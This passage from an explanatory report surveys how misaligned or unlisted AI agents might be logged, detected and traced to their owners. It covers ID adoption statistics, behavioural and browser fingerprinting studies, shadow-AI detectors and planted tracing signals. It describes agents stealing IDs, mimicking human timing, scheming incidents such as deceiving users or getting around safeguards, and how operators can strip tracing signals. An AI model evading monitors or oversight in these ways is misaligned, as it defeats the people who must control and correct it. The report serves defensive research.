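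Zhao recommends that standards require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action. Existing rules don't require this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which begins to apply in December 2027, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute. A current internet draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident records, but its minimum fields don't include details such as an email's recipient. From a log with only those fields, an auditor could confirm that an agent had sent an email, but not whether it went to a colleague or a journalist.

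Whoever holds the log needs to keep it out of the agent's reach. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's general security controls already cover separating duties and protecting audit records from alteration and deletion. For a company worried about its own agent, keeping the log on a separate machine with separate credentials may be enough, since the company wants to know what the agent did.

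Outsiders also have to worry that the company might tamper with the log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building logs and the businesses that deploy agents responsible for configuring them. Where several agents work together, whoever coordinates them has to keep the records coherent. Any of these parties might want to hide an embarrassing entry, so someone independent should hold at least the hashes. Dai and colleagues showed that a model provider can sometimes do this, because the provider's own copies of 708 model calls exactly matched the researchers' ledger.

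The records also have to be kept for longer than a patient agent might go undetected. Sardianos and colleagues note that the AI Act's minimum retention period of six months is short compared with how long intruders can stay in a network. Hashes are small enough to keep for years and can later prove that a surviving record is genuine, but they can't restore one that has been discarded.

A program should first compare the records automatically, because the people and AI models in *Hearsay* either missed more than half of the alterations or wrongly flagged about two in five genuine records. The log then needs readers who have a reason to care, such as the website owners who watch for false certificates, and someone with the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff had warning signs in June 2026 but let the test continue.

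## Whether an agent without an ID stands out and can be traced

An agent that shows no ID and stays out of the logs may attract attention for that reason. Defenders argue that if nearly every lawful agent shows an ID, the few that don't are worth investigating. Similarly, a missing number plate is suspicious on a car, because almost every honest driver has one, but not on a bicycle, because bicycles don't normally carry them.

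### How much a missing ID reveals

Suppose agents contact a group of services in 1,000,000 sessions a day, and 100 of those sessions come from misaligned agents without IDs. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a session without an ID is one of the 100:

P(M | no ID) = P(no ID | M) × P(M) / P(no ID)

M means that the session comes from a misaligned agent. Here P(M) is 0.0001, and P(no ID | M) is 1 because none of these agents shows an ID. P(M | no ID) therefore depends on P(no ID), the share of all sessions that lack an ID. Nearly all sessions without an ID are lawful.

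| Lawful agent sessions with an ID | Lawful sessions without an ID | Misaligned share of sessions without an ID |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 499,950 | 0.02% |
| 99% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.9%, plus 1,000,000 human sessions | 1,001,000 | 0.01% |

At 99% adoption, an investigator would have to check about 100 sessions without IDs to find one misaligned agent, compared with only 11 at 99.9%.

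The last row adds a million sessions by people, assuming the services can't tell people from agents. People don't carry agent IDs, so all their sessions go into the suspicious group. The misaligned share of that group falls to 0.01%, which is what an investigator would get by picking agent sessions at random.

Stolen IDs also weaken the inference. If 80 of the 100 misaligned sessions show a stolen ID, only 20 remain among the sessions without one, and at 99.9% adoption the misaligned share of those sessions falls from 9% to 2%. An investigator who checked every session without an ID would miss the 80 with stolen IDs, even if adoption rose further. Wider adoption also gives a misaligned agent more reason to steal an ID, because going without one becomes more conspicuous.

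The figure of 100 is an assumption. With 10 misaligned sessions instead, the share at 99.9% adoption would be about 1%.

Adoption is far below these levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 deployed agents, found that only 7 publish stable identifying details that a website can verify. For 21, it found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI, and the traffic from 6 explicitly resembles that of ordinary human users. These are counts of products, so a few popular agents with IDs could still account for a large share of sessions. But if a website treated a missing ID as suspicious today, most of the agents it flagged would belong to ordinary customers.

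Adoption has to be nearly universal only among the visitors to a particular service, which is much easier to achieve. Suppose a bank runs an interface that only its business customers' software can use, and 9,995 of its 10,000 daily sessions carry IDs. If one of the other five comes from a misaligned agent, each session without an ID has a 20% chance of being that one. The bank could reasonably investigate all five in a morning.

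On the open web, services receive visits from both people and agents. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than 50% of internet traffic is now non-human. Much of that comes from crawlers that collect pages for search engines or AI training, so the ratio of people to agents is probably higher than the equal split in the example. A service can therefore infer very little from a missing ID unless it can tell people from agents.

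### Telling agents from people

Practitioners disagree about whether agents can be told apart from humans. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues in an interview, "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them." He recommended watching for harmful activity and treating agents like any other intruder.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest he was too pessimistic about current agents. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They ran seven AI browsing agents through it 1,000 times each and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. A classifier trained on how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse could separate all seven agents from people and from one another. Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven.

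Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, examined technical details of each visitor's connection and browser rather than its behaviour. Between January and May 2026, they sent six agents to websites protected by common anti-bot tools. Some agents got past every tool, but the technical details were enough to distinguish all six from people and from each other. The agents' attempts to avoid detection often made them easier to detect.

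Wang and colleagues found browser details much less useful, because several of their agents shared the same ones. The studies tested different sets of agents, and Fayolle and colleagues also used information about the network connection, which may explain the difference. Both studies found ways to detect the agents, but the defences that websites actually use mostly missed them.

These results fall far short of what the Bayes example requires. If a detector correctly clears 99% of the million human sessions, 10,000 people remain in the suspicious group and the misaligned share is only 0.9%. The detector would have to clear 99.99% of people to bring the share back to about 8%. Wang and colleagues collected 546 records of human use and set aside a fifth of their data for testing, or about 109 human records. Even a perfect score on 109 records can't rule out an error rate of 2.7%, which would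 mean wrongly flagging 27,000 people a day. Fayolle and colleagues had an even smaller comparison group, because it came from the researchers' own machines.

The classifier in *FP-Agent* was also trained and tested on the same seven agents. A misaligned agent running on unfamiliar software might not resemble any of them, and Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

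Mistakes in detecting agents burden people who have done nothing wrong. Hadfield and colleagues say an ID system should keep friction low for people who must prove that they are not agents. With a 1% error rate, a service would challenge 10,000 people a day to catch at most 100 agents.

### Which traces are hard to fake

A service could also look for signs of misbehaviour without first deciding whether a visitor is a person or an agent. Bollinger and colleagues consider 12 traces that a system outside human control might leave, and rate each on how feasible it is to observe and how much it reveals.

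They give the lowest value to inhuman timing, such as working for days without a break or posting twice within a millisecond. One agent was active on a code repository for 56 hours without stopping. But all three experts interviewed about behaviour doubted that timing would remain useful, because an agent can easily mimic a human schedule, though timing may still expose careless agents.

A lack of online history behind an account is another clue with a similar weakness. The accounts of people who value their privacy can also lack a history, and AI systems can already help build a false one.

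The same three experts considered an agent's output the most reliable sign. They would look for work far more thorough than the task needs, and for great skill spent on a trivial goal. The July attack fits the second description well, since the agents used so much skill to pass a test. But Hugging Face could see only the skill, and could not tell that the goal was trivial until it learned who had sent the agents. This sign is therefore more useful to an agent's developer or owner than to its victim.

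Bollinger and colleagues also rate users' reports highly. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searched more than 183,000 chatbot transcripts shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, such as deceiving a user or getting around a safeguard, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. Finding these cases didn't require agent IDs, but it did require a user to notice something odd and post it, and an agent working alone has no user to do so.

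These ratings are expert judgements. When the study appeared in June 2026, there was no confirmed case of an autonomous AI attack to test them against.

### Finding unlisted agents on a company's own computers

Unlike a website, a company can look inside the machine where an agent runs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how much this helps to detect "shadow AI", which is AI software that employees use without their employer's approval. Most shadow AI has nothing to do with misalignment, but it is a good example of agents missing from a company's list of agents.

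Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone cannot identify such agents. For any agent, a programmer can build what they call a behavioural twin, an ordinary program that takes the same actions at the same times but contacts a normal web service instead of an AI model. A detector that looks only at behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

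The researchers tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were twins. Two simple behaviour-based rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. One rule missed three agents and the other missed two. The researchers' detector also checks which service a program connects to and what AI software is present. It flagged none of the harmless workloads, and in most of its five runs it caught all 12 agents, including one that used a model running on the laptop itself.

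The detector did worse when conditions were less favorable. In a separate test, it found an agent that worked intermittently in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments. It also missed all three agents that the researchers set up to probe its known limits.

Even the good results call for some caution, because the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on some of the same tests. The tests also included only nine harmless workloads. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless program in five would still make no errors on nine of them about 13% of the time.

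A company can compare the agents it detects with the IDs it has issued, which is still a promising way to make a missing ID informative. Since the detector looks for software, it doesn't flag employees for lacking an ID. The comparison won't catch a patient misaligned agent, because that agent has a valid ID.

### Tracing an agent through what it reads

Once an agent has attracted suspicion, somebody still has to find out whose it is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without an ID or the agent's cooperation. The method relies on evidence that is split between the victim and the model provider. The victim sees what the agent does but not which account is behind it, while the provider sees the account and the text going into the model but not what the agent does in the world.

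Suppose the agent that ordered six car seats had no ID and is now emailing the shop about delivery. The shop reports it to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which puts a unique reference code into the shop's next email. When the agent reads the email, the code goes to its model and into the model provider's log. The authorised body then sends providers the code and the approximate time. The provider whose log contains the code can identify the session and the account.

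The agent can't avoid this just by refusing to cooperate, because its model has to receive the email before the agent can decide anything about it. Any long string that appears only in what the agent reads can serve as the code, even if nobody planted it. The stolen credentials that linked OpenAI to the July attack served much the same purpose.

An exact code is reliable only if it reaches the model unchanged. Summarising or transcribing can destroy it by accident, and an operator who wants to stay hidden may remove it on purpose. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals carried by meaning rather than exact text, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the style of a web page. These signals are common individually, but a combination can be distinctive. For conversations, they list 30 such signals. If the authorised body secretly picks 5 of them, it has 142,506 possible combinations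 to choose from. The provider then looks for sessions that contain, say, at least three of the five.

The researchers tried this on 200,000 synthetic conversations, a collection of real web pages, and an agent attempting 15 hacking exercises. The table gives results with five signals per session. Its last two columns show how many marked sessions the provider still found when an operator tried to remove the signals.

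| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found if the operator didn't know the list | Found if the operator knew the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The method continued to work well on web pages, which tend to show the same property in many places. In conversations, it mostly failed against an operator who knew the list.

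Removing signals also damaged the agent's work, because the signals were part of what it needed to read. In separate runs with six signals, the agent's success rate in the hacking exercises fell from 39% to 17%. An operator who also knew the provider's matching rule could avoid every match, but under the strict settings used for that test, this meant giving up 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages. That loss might deter a scammer, but it might not deter a misaligned agent with one important task and plenty of time.

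Even a low rate of false matches is a problem when many conversations are searched. If 10,000 conversations are under way during the period searched, a 1.5% rate produces 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. Repeating the process with new signals would greatly reduce that number. If errors are independent, an average of 0.03 innocent conversations would match in all three of three rounds, while the right one would do so about 90% of the time. Errors may not be fully independent, since a user who naturally writes in many of the listed ways would match more often.

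The tests were also easier than real use in some respects. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. No commercial provider searched its own logs.

### What the provider has to do

The method depends entirely on the model provider, which Chocron and colleagues assume keeps its logs, searches them honestly and doesn't warn the account holder. The victim usually doesn't know which provider to ask, so they have to ask all of them, and a single refusal could leave the agent unidentified. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees called voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

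The method covers open-weight models that a company hosts for customers, but not an agent that runs its model on its operator's own hardware. If the agent uses a stolen account, the search leads to the account's real owner, but the provider can still close the account.

The authorised body also has to deliver the signals to the agent. This is easy if the agent answers emails or phone calls. Otherwise the body has to predict where the agent will go next, which is feasible if the agent keeps harassing the same person but much harder if it attacks once and leaves.

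Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but they argue that this takes too long to repeat for every harmful agent. Searching a few minutes of logs could replace much of that work, and lawful users wouldn't have to identify themselves in advance. The search would include lawful users' conversations, though, so the researchers want providers to accept only authorised requests and keep a record of each one.

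### Acting on a suspicion in time

A missing ID can justify a mild response without being strong evidence of misalignment. Suppose that turning away a lawful session costs a service £2 in lost business. At 99.9% adoption, the service would turn away 1,000 lawful sessions to stop 100 misaligned ones, at a cost of £2,000. This is worthwhile if a misaligned session would do more than £20 of damage on average. If the service would also turn away a million people without IDs, the cost rises to about £2 million, and the average damage would have to exceed £20,000. A bank that handles large transfers might still refuse anyone who won't identify themselves, but a shop selling car seats would not.

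Investigating a session without an ID takes more time than refusing it. If a person needs ten minutes to review a session, reviewing the 1,100 sessions that lack IDs each day at 99.9% adoption would take about 183 hours, or the full working day of 23 people. An agent may need only a few minutes to do damage. Bollinger and colleagues say that investigations based on public information usually take hours, days or weeks. They recommend that AI sort the signals first and that people judge the cases it flags.

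Somebody must then be responsible for acting on the result. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but Bollinger and colleagues found that no mechanism commits a government or company to investigate these reports. Similarly, under the protocol in *Who Owns This Agent?*, a provider that finds a match can warn the account holder, slow the account down or suspend it, but the provider decides whether and when to do so.

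Providers could agree in advance to pause a matching account for an hour while a person reviews it. In the conversation example, pausing after one round of signals would interrupt about 150 innocent customers as well as the agent. Pausing after three rounds would probably interrupt no innocent customers, but the agent could carry on between rounds.
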